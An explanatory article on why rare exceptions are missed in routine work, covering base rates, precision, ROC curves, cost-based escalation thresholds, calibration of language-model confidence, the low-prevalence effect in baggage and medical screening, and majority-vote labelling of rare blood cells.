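# Training AI agents to catch rare exceptions in routine work

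## Why rare exceptions are easy to miss: base rates, costs and thresholds

Much routine work consists of giving the same answer repeatedly. Clerks pay refunds, baggage screeners clear suitcases, moderators approve comments, and software agents built on language models now settle customer requests and run commands in much the same way. A few cases are exceptions, where carrying on as usual would be wrong. Whoever handles an exception should stop, or escalate by passing the decision to a person or a more careful reviewer. People, classifiers and language-model agents all miss some exceptions. Some of the reasons involve attention and judgement, while others are arithmetic and apply to any observer, human or machine.

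Suppose a company receives 100,000 refund requests a year. An agent should pay 99,900 of them and refer the other 100 to a person, perhaps because a thief has taken over the account or the customer never bought the goods. The base rate of exceptions, also called their prevalence, is therefore 0.1%. An agent that approves every request without reading it is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the 100 exceptions.

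### What accuracy hides

Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructed the figures. Finley had made 2,803 forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather. But that forecaster would have missed every tornado, while Finley had forecast tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred.

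In the same table, Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, so his catch rate, or recall, was about 55% and his miss rate was 45%. The false-alarm rate is the share of routine cases that an observer wrongly flags. Finley forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, a rate of 2.6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are exceptions, here 28 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the "false alarm ratio" that meteorologists also use, which divides false alarms by all flagged cases and so equals one minus precision. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, an Australian teaching page on forecast verification, gives a ratio of 72% for the same forecasts.

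Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better single score, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and the forecaster who always says "no" scores zero.

Learning algorithms can also ignore rare cases. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reports that when all classes but one were rare, C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often pruned the tree to a single node. That node assigned every case to the common class, which makes the classifier useless where missing a rare case is a serious error.

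### From the base rate to precision

Suppose the company installs a detector that catches 90% of exceptions and wrongly flags 1% of routine requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests are exceptions, it flags 90 exceptions and 999 routine requests. A reviewer who opens all 1,089 will find that about 8% are real exceptions.

Many people expect a much higher figure because they focus on how good the detector is and forget how rare its targets are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, cites earlier work that found that GPT-4 makes this error about as often as people do. It also cites work in which stating a problem in counts of cases reduced the error in both.

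The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate, r for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Among N cases there are πN exceptions, of which the detector flags rπN, and (1 − π)N routine cases, of which it flags f(1 − π)N. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In terms of odds the rule is shorter. The odds that a flagged case is an exception equal the odds before the flag, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f. For the refund detector, odds of 1 to 999 times 90 give 90 to 999. A flag makes an exception 90 times likelier in odds and still leaves it improbable. Here is the same detector on streams with different base rates:

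| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 cases | False flags per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The top row shows the results a developer gets when exceptions make up half the test set, and the bottom row shows the results the reviewer gets at work. Improving the catch rate hardly helps the reviewer. Even a detector that caught all 100 exceptions would reach a precision of only 9.1% at the same false-alarm rate. For half of all flags to be genuine, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

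Conferences have begun to screen papers for references that a language model invented, and Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested the automatic checkers in *HALLMARK*. They assumed that about 2% of references are fabricated, which they consider realistic for a conference. At that rate, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the independent checkers in their main comparison, at about 16%. It wrongly flags only 5% of genuine references but misses more than half of the fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 92% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 16% of genuine ones, which by the formula gives a precision of about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches nearly as many but wrongly flags 70%, so its precision is below 3%. These models are no longer the newest, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. The checkers rank in the same order of precision at any base rate, because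 changing the base rate multiplies the odds that a flagged reference is fabricated by the same factor for every checker. Precision doesn't account for the harm done by a missed fabrication, however, so the checker with the highest precision may not be the most useful.

### The ROC curve and its area

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more exceptions but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen exception scores higher than a randomly chosen routine case. It is 1.0 for a detector that ranks every exception above every routine case and 0.5 for one that ranks at random. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues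 (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give an equivalent definition in which AUROC is one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each exception's score in turn.

Neither the curve nor its area depends on the base rate, because each axis is a share within one class. If a tester discards nine-tenths of the exceptions at random, the catch rate among the rest stays the same, apart from sampling noise, and the false-alarm rate doesn't change because it is calculated only from routine cases. Precision does change, because it is calculated from both classes. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this on simulated data by measuring a classifier on 5,000 cases of each class, using the formula to predict its precision with one positive for every ten negatives, and then measuring its precision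 on such a set. The predicted and measured values agreed well. The argument assumes that only the proportions of exceptions and routine cases change, while the kinds of cases in each class stay the same. If the routine cases become trickier, the false-alarm rate rises.

A detector can have a high AUROC even when few of the cases it flags are real exceptions. A simulated example in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision across all thresholds of 0.32. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

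Researchers disagree about how to evaluate classifiers when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall. In their smallest example, which has 20 cases, a classifier with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has an accuracy of 0.6 whether there are ten positives or five, but its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. McDermott and colleagues reject the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve is always better than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for comparing models on unbalanced classes. They prove that the precision-recall area improves most when a wrong ordering is corrected near the top of the score list, whereas AUROC improves equally with every correction. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the orderings that matter are near the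 bottom, among the exceptions that scored low.

Their argument is persuasive for choosing between models, but AUROC still doesn't predict how reviewers will spend their day, which was Saito and Rehmsmeier's concern. For an agent already at work, neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve is enough. Its operator needs the base rate, plus the catch rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. The catch rate is the hardest of these to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 refund requests contains one exception on average.

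### When escalation is worth its cost

In 1887 General William Hazen ended the army's tornado forecasts. According to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the belief at the time was that a forecast would eventually do more harm than the tornado. This was a judgement about relative harm, which no error rate could have settled.

The judgement can be made explicit. Let c be the cost of a review and C the cost of a missed exception, and let p be the probability that a case is an exception, given everything the agent knows about it. Approving the case costs pC on average. Escalating it costs c, whatever the case turns out to be. Escalation is the cheaper choice when pC is greater than c, that is, when

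p > c / C

The ratio c/C is the escalation threshold. If a review costs $5 in staff time (c) and a missed exception costs $5,000 (C), the threshold is 0.1%. An agent that is 99.8% sure a request is fine should still send it for review, because the remaining 0.2% chance of an exception is above the threshold.

With these costs, the refund company would pay the same for reviewing everything (100,000 reviews) as for approving everything (100 misses, each worth 1,000 reviews). Using the detector costs about a ninth as much, the equivalent of 11,089 reviews, with 1,089 for its flags and 10,000 for its ten misses. Its precision of 8% is therefore acceptable here. If a missed exception cost only ten reviews, approving everything would cost 1,000 and using the detector would cost 1,189, so the company would do better to switch it off. The two options break even when C is about twelve times c, because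 the threshold then equals the 8.3% chance that a flagged request is an exception.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classic analysis of a classifier that may decline to decide. In Chow's model, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain whenever the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. In the refund stream, the usual answer is "approve" and its expected cost is pC, which gives the rule above. Many organisations cannot express the costs of reviews and accidents in the same unit. Franc and colleagues show that such an organisation may instead fix the error rate it will tolerate among the cases it decides automatically, or the share of cases it must decide automatically. They prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of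 policy, which ranks cases by expected loss and abstains above a threshold that depends on the formulation.

Elkan worked out the more general case, in which each combination of decision and true class has its own cost. The general threshold reduces to c/C when a review costs the same for an exception as for a routine case. An easy mistake is to count the cost of the review only when the case proves harmless, which gives c/(c + C) instead. The difference is negligible at C = 1,000c, but at C = 2c it moves the threshold from a half to a third. Elkan found a mistake of this type in the cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigned no cost to turning away a bad borrower and a cost of one unit to turning away a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

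Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but the threshold for a $1,000 purchase is just under 4%. Using a single threshold for all refunds would likewise ignore how much money is at stake in each.

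### Calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer

The rule assumes that p is calibrated. An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the requests it gives a 2% chance of being exceptions, 2% are exceptions. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. If 0.1% of refund requests are exceptions, an agent that gave every request a 0.1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell exceptions from ordinary requests.

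Developers often enrich a training set with exceptions because the natural stream has so few. The classifier is then calibrated for the enriched set, and its probabilities are too high for the natural stream. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes reports a 90% chance of an exception, the correct figure for the refund stream is 0.9%. The agent should still escalate, because 0.9% is nine times the 0.1% threshold, but a person who read "90%" on the screen would badly overestimate the chance of an exception.

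When the threshold is small, even small errors in the agent's probability estimate matter. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the rule from the agent's side: it should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 − c/C. The paper also proves that any constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost. If C = 1,000c and an agent is overconfident by half a percentage point, it will escalate only when the true probability of error is above 0.6%, six times the correct threshold of 0.1%. The thresholds that language models follow in practice, which the paper also measured, vary widely.

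Language models' stated confidence is much cruder than that. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports expected calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.27 for four models. Refitting the stated values to observed accuracy reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032, so the stated values do carry usable information. But even the smallest of these errors is five times a threshold of 0.001. This comparison is rough, because the average error over all cases may differ from the error near the threshold.

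An agent's confidence scores can also be too coarse for the threshold it needs. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the model Qwen3-32B for its confidence in classifying a standard set of short texts. It gave only eight different values. More than half of its answers were exactly 95%, and the highest was 98%. An agent limited to those values would escalate every case if it needed 99.9% confidence to approve. Lowering the threshold to 98% would mean treating a missed exception as only 50 times as bad as a review. To get finer scores, the researchers weighted each digit of the answer by the probability the model gave it. This produced at least 630 distinct values per data set without extra calls to the model, but a two-digit scale still cannot go above 99%.

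*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The other assumption is that the reviewer never makes mistakes, but real reviewers do. If a reviewer recognised only half of the exceptions passed up to them, the threshold would double.

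### Three ways to miss an exception

A miss rate counts failures without distinguishing their causes. Suppose an agent approves a $4,000 refund to a bank account that the customer added yesterday. It may not have noticed that the account was new, because it didn't open the account history or overlooked the relevant line. It may have noticed but judged the request allowed, reasoning that customers do change banks. Or it may have estimated a 3% chance of fraud and approved the refund because it escalates only above 10%. If C = 1,000c, the proper threshold is about 0.1%, so an estimate of 3% was thirty times what it needed to escalate.

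Lowering the threshold directly fixes the last of these failures by moving the agent along its existing ROC curve. If an agent never looked at the account history, however, it will have given the request an ordinary score, and a threshold low enough to flag that request would also flag thousands of harmless ones. That agent needs to inspect more. An agent that misjudged what it saw needs a clearer rule, or training that pairs exceptions with look-alikes, which are permitted cases that closely resemble forbidden ones.

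*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a paper on classifiers that can abstain, draws a related distinction between ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available features do not settle the answer, and novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. More examples will not always resolve ambiguity. If honest and fraudulent requests look identical on the form, the classifier needs another field. To detect novelty, a developer can put a filter in front of the classifier that checks only whether a case resembles the training data. This filter might catch a refund request in a new format, but it would pass the $4,000 request, because every element of that request is familiar and only the combination is suspicious.

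An investigator can try to tell the three failures apart by rerunning the case and, each time, making just one change, which could be pointing out the new bank account, stating the rule about recently added accounts, or stating the two costs. Pointing out the account gives a result that is hard to interpret, because it also hints that the account matters, so an agent that had seen the account and dismissed it might change its answer too. The log of what the agent opened is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether the agent took in what was on the page.

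## Searching baggage and scans for rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists search for targets that appear in well under 1% of the images they view. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A detector with a fixed threshold misses the same share whether targets are common or rare.

### Miss rates in the laboratory and in a phone game

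In the best-known demonstration, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images that loosely resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers answered "present" or "absent" to each image and then learned whether they were right. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one. They missed 16% when 10% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. False alarms were negligible.

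Experimenters cannot easily test much lower rates, because at a prevalence of 0.1% a volunteer would have to search 20,000 images to meet 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of hand luggage. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

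The game was not a controlled experiment, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that the overall base rate can be misleading, because people also respond to how often each kind of target appears. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it.

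### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Wolfe and colleagues attribute the effect to observers demanding more evidence before saying "present" and giving up the search sooner.

Signal detection theory describes the first change. Suppose each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies from image to image along a bell curve, and the curve for images with targets lies further to the right than the curve for images without. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to say "present", measured from the midpoint between the peaks. If r is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

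sensitivity = z(r) − z(f)

criterion = −½ (z(r) + z(f))

An observer who changes only the criterion moves along a single ROC curve. A change in sensitivity means a different curve.

Figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) show the difference. Volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food. The last two columns here come from applying the formulas to the average rates of ten volunteers.

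| Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity stays about the same while the criterion more than doubles. The close match in sensitivity is partly luck, since the three false-alarm rates are based on about seven, four and six errors. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger dataset. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, they pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of about half with one of 30% or less. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. Professional screeners and radiologists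 did not differ reliably from novices.

Some of this shift is sensible. By Bayes' rule, when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the evidence has to be 99 times as strong to leave the screener equally sure. Even an ideal observer with a fixed escalation threshold would therefore miss a larger share of rare targets. Whether people shift too far depends on how much harm a miss does, and volunteers who are told only that misses are serious don't know exactly how much harm to assume.

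The second change is that observers stop searching sooner. In a crowded image, the observer checks one item after another and says "present" if an item passes the criterion. If none does, the observer must decide when to give up. After a long run of correct "absent" answers, short searches seem safe, and eventually the observer ends a search before looking at the target.

Eye tracking can distinguish targets that people never look at from targets they look at but don't report. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 letters, with each target present on 10% of trials. In the ordinary block, the students missed 32% of targets. They never looked directly at 17.8% of targets, and they looked at about another 14% without reporting them. A looser criterion for reporting a target would help only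 with those that people look at and reject.

Another experiment tested whether people miss rare targets simply because they press "absent" faster and faster after hundreds of repetitions. Wolfe and Van Wert raised target prevalence to 98%, which made "present" the usual answer. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes their abstract, which reports that false alarms rose, as a looser criterion would predict, but the frequent "present" responses did not get faster. People therefore seem to shift their criterion in either direction as prevalence changes, but to speed up only when the frequent answer is "absent".

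### Hasty answers that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were not mainly failures of perception. Their volunteers did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Ten of them, whose results are in the table above, could not change their answers. Another ten could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer.

Before corrections, the second group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at the three prevalence levels, much like the first. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Misses made up 94% of all corrections, although nobody told the volunteers when they were wrong. Response times in the first group also fit the explanation that observers see the target but have already pressed "absent". People answered an average of 231 milliseconds faster before a miss than before a hit, and they slowed down by 161 milliseconds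 just after a miss, as if they had noticed the error.

The table of criteria cannot rule out a habit of pressing "absent" too early, because such a habit lowers both catches and false alarms, just as a stricter criterion does.

In Fleck and Mitroff's study, the miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare. They concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct themselves, but with ten people per group, the study was too small to dismiss the difference. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tested the idea on simulated X-ray baggage, where objects overlap and targets are harder to make out. Their observers could also correct themselves, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Haste probably explains much of the effect in quick, easy searches and less of it in difficult ones.

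Real jobs also differ in how long people look at each image. According to Fleck and Mitroff, a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a baggage screener three to five seconds on a bag. A button to bring back the last bag would be a simple precaution for the screener. A similar button would help the radiologist less, because the radiologist has more time to notice a slip before answering.

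### When people widen the category instead

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite effect. They showed people items one at a time from a continuous range, such as dots from purple to blue, and asked them to classify each one. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. A screener who behaved this way would flag more harmless bags as weapons became rarer.

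Feedback seems to determine whether people miss more targets or raise more false alarms when targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% of trials in one block and 20% in the other. The 106 people who were told after every trial whether they were right missed a larger share of targets in the 20% block and gave up sooner. For another 98 people, who got no feedback, miss rate and search time did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms in the 20% block.

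Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern across the literature. Feedback after every trial increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by almost one standard deviation, though the estimate is imprecise (0.1 to 1.9). Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

Their explanation is that most feedback at low prevalence is "correct, nothing there", which teaches people that targets are scarce and leads them to expect an empty image. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may start to wonder whether they are missing targets. That doubt can cancel the prevalence effect, or reverse it when the items are ambiguous. In searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias toward answering "absent" without reliably producing a bias toward "present". The blood-cell result matters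 for people who label training data.

People can learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found miss rates of 31%, but they announced on screen whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, and warned people not to answer "absent" automatically. Misses therefore probably depend on people believing that targets are rare, however they come to believe it. Professional screeners certainly believe it, even though nobody tells them when they miss a weapon.

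### Planting targets to keep people looking

Many remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues recount that showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at made no difference, and that filming them improved detection in general but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Having two people search has produced mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the early measures that Wolfe and colleagues tried in seven experiments, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only measure that raised detection of rare targets was a short burst of trials with frequent targets and full feedback in the middle of the ordinary work, and it also raised false alarms.

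Becker and colleagues compared a burst of target-rich trials with targets planted among ordinary trials. Their 102 students did 250 ordinary trials, with targets in 10% of them and no feedback. Some also did a burst of 50 trials, half with targets. The others had 50 planted targets at random points, each followed by a red circle showing where it was. Both methods raised the catch rate on ordinary trials by a similar amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so rare that the experiment could hardly have detected a modest increase in them.

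The experiment added one planted target for every five ordinary trials, which raised the prevalence of targets, real and planted combined, from 10% to 25%. An airport would struggle to insert fake weapons at such a high rate, one in every six images.

Planted targets also helped students find only targets of the same kind. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. In the eye-tracking experiment, four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter, and the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students inspected no more letters than before, about 16.5 of the 24 when no target was present, but they looked first at letters that resembled the target they had met most often, which explains why the benefit was specific to that target. A final experiment indicated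 that the benefit came from making targets seem more frequent, and not from the feedback alone.

Combined with the phone game results, this is a problem for anyone who wants to use planted exceptions against an unfamiliar threat. People miss the rarest kinds of target most often, and a designer cannot plant a kind they haven't thought of.

Training only on bags that contain targets has a different drawback, which is more false alarms. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on simulated bags of which 100%, 50% or 20% contained a weapon, then tested everyone at 20%. When the test used unfamiliar weapons, students who had seen a weapon in every training bag found more of them but wrongly flagged 42% of harmless bags, compared with 2% for those trained at 20%. The first group had also seen far more weapons, so a further study showed every group 100 weapons. Students trained only on bags with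 weapons then no longer found more of them, but they still raised more false alarms. People seem to need many examples of both targets and harmless bags.

### Looking for the most similar item

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues tested another approach. They asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there, so nobody could end a search simply by answering "absent". The prevalence effect was strong under ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect it under the new ones in any of three experiments with 40 to 44 adults each.

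But every harmless bag now produces a suspect item, and someone must decide what to do about it. Gillies and Kosovicheva added that step by asking people to choose the item most similar to a target and then say whether it was one. Becker and colleagues report that the prevalence effect returned in the second answer. The strategy may still bring more targets to the observer's attention, but it doesn't solve the criterion problem.

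### Planted threats and covert tests at airports

Airports already use planted exceptions as a remedy. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener at once when they have spotted a fake. Many countries require it. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses it to keep screeners attentive and to measure their performance. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the congressional audit office, managers check each screener's results every month, and anyone who falls below a secret target percentage has to retrain. Officials may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and they review images that screeners often miss to check whether those images are unrealistically hard.

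This is good evidence that planting exceptions in live work is practical, but much weaker evidence that it helps screeners catch real weapons. The laboratory results make a benefit plausible if the fakes are frequent enough and resemble the real threats. GAO could not determine whether the practice helps, because nearly 14% of US airports reported no results in 2013 and the auditors judged the data too unreliable to discuss. Software problems had left the system switched off on some new machines for long periods. The TSA later carried out GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

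In medicine, an alternative to planted cases is double reading, where two people examine each scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested both in simulated breast screening and found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Becker and colleagues say that bursts of frequent targets could in theory work in mammography.

Covert tests, in which investigators try to carry weapons or explosives through a checkpoint, come closer to measuring how often screeners miss threats on the job. ABC News reported in 2015 that US checkpoints had failed 95% of such tests. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source familiar with a new classified report whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied that they were "in the ballpark".

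These rates are far higher than any in the baggage experiments, but they do not measure the prevalence effect. A test can fail because of the scanner or the procedure, even when the screener makes no mistake. There is also no comparison with checkpoints where weapons are common, so it is unknown how many of the failures were due to rarity.

The official results remain secret, sometimes even from the people who could act on them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general completed another round of covert tests in 2025. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA's formal response.

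## Labelling rare cancer cells for training data

When someone labelling training data misses a cancerous cell, the image enters the training set marked as normal, and a classifier trained on it may learn to label similar cells as normal. Labelling companies usually guard against this by asking several people to label each image and taking the majority answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this safeguard can fail when targets are rare.

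Volunteers looked at images of white blood cells and had to pick out blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists had supplied the correct answers.

### When a majority vote misses more than one person

The first study reanalyses an experiment in which students knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts but got no feedback. When 10% were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The researchers simulated a crowd by drawing seven students' answers for each image and taking the majority. The crowd made fewer errors than one student in most conditions, but when 10% of the cells were blasts, it missed more of them, and the miss rate rose as the crowd grew from one to seven.

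Suppose each labeller recognises a blast with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The crowd's catch rate is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p when p is above a half and lower when p is below it. The same reasoning extends to seven people:

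| Miss rate of one person | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |

At 51.1% the vote does little extra damage, but the company has paid for seven labels and got nothing for six of them.

Even the top row is optimistic, because labellers share errors. They all expect blasts to be rare, and they tend to find the same cells difficult. If 30% of blasts look so ordinary that everybody misses them, and everybody recognises the rest, a crowd of any size will miss 30%, just as one person would.

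Instead of requiring a majority, the company could label a cell as a blast if at least one of three students votes for it. Three independent students would then miss only about 13% of blasts (0.511³), but they could raise up to three times as many false alarms as a single student. A majority vote suits a company that minds both kinds of error equally.

### Changing the feedback but not the images

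The second study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the six researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. Many users have some medical training. In a companion paper, *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (2026), the same team had details for 85 users, of whom 32 were medical students and 21 worked outside medicine.

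The experiment used the app's normal routine. A third of the images had known answers, which users saw after responding, and their responses to these images determined their place on the leaderboard. The other two-thirds were the images to be labelled, and users got no feedback on them. Blasts always made up 20% of the images to be labelled, but either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. Some users answered yes or no, while others moved a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast. The researchers randomly divided the app's users among the four combinations, and 290 people took part.

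With balanced feedback, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, however they gave their answers, which brought their two error rates much closer together. The same was true of crowds of nine. Since the images to be labelled were the same in every condition, the difference came from the feedback images.

An earlier study on the same app helps explain why feedback on some images affects answers to others. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed labels for skin lesions from a pool of 803 users. People applied a stricter criterion for calling a lesion a melanoma after a block with feedback and 20% melanomas, and a looser one after a block with feedback and 50% melanomas. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next, and people's ability to tell melanomas from moles hardly changed in any condition. Balanced feedback therefore probably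 moves labellers along their ROC curve without improving that ability, which is still useful to a company that would rather have false alarms than misses.

Hiring experts only partly solves the problem. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) gave similar images to medical professionals and novices. With feedback, both groups were more reluctant to call a cell a blast at 20% prevalence than at 50%, though the effect was smaller for professionals. Withholding feedback largely removed the effect, but novices who did the feedback blocks first remained reluctant afterwards, even when half the cells were blasts again. Withholding feedback may therefore come too late for labellers who have already learned that blasts are rare.

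### Recalibrating the labels

Stated probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers, but people are often overconfident or lean towards one answer. Epping and colleagues corrected for both by adjusting the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

The slope α corrects confidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 20% becomes 33% and a stated 80% becomes 67%, which suits an overconfident labeller. The intercept β corrects a bias towards one answer. Keeping α at 0.5 and raising β to 1 turns the same 20% into 58%. The researchers estimated both numbers from the feedback images, whose correct labels they knew. A few images can be enough. In an experiment with balanced images, reported in the companion paper by Epping and colleagues, the crowd's labels were 82.6% accurate when the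 fit used two known images per person, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten.

They recalibrated each person's answers separately, then averaged nine people's answers for each image, and in some versions recalibrated the average as well. These are the approximate results when the feedback images contained 20% blasts:

| Type of label | One person's misses | One person's false alarms | Crowd's misses | Crowd's false alarms |
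|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | under 3% |
| Stated probability | 35–40% | 10–15% | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Recalibrated per person | 58% | 3% | 55% | under 3% |
| Recalibrated per person, then as a crowd | – | – | 9% | 3% |

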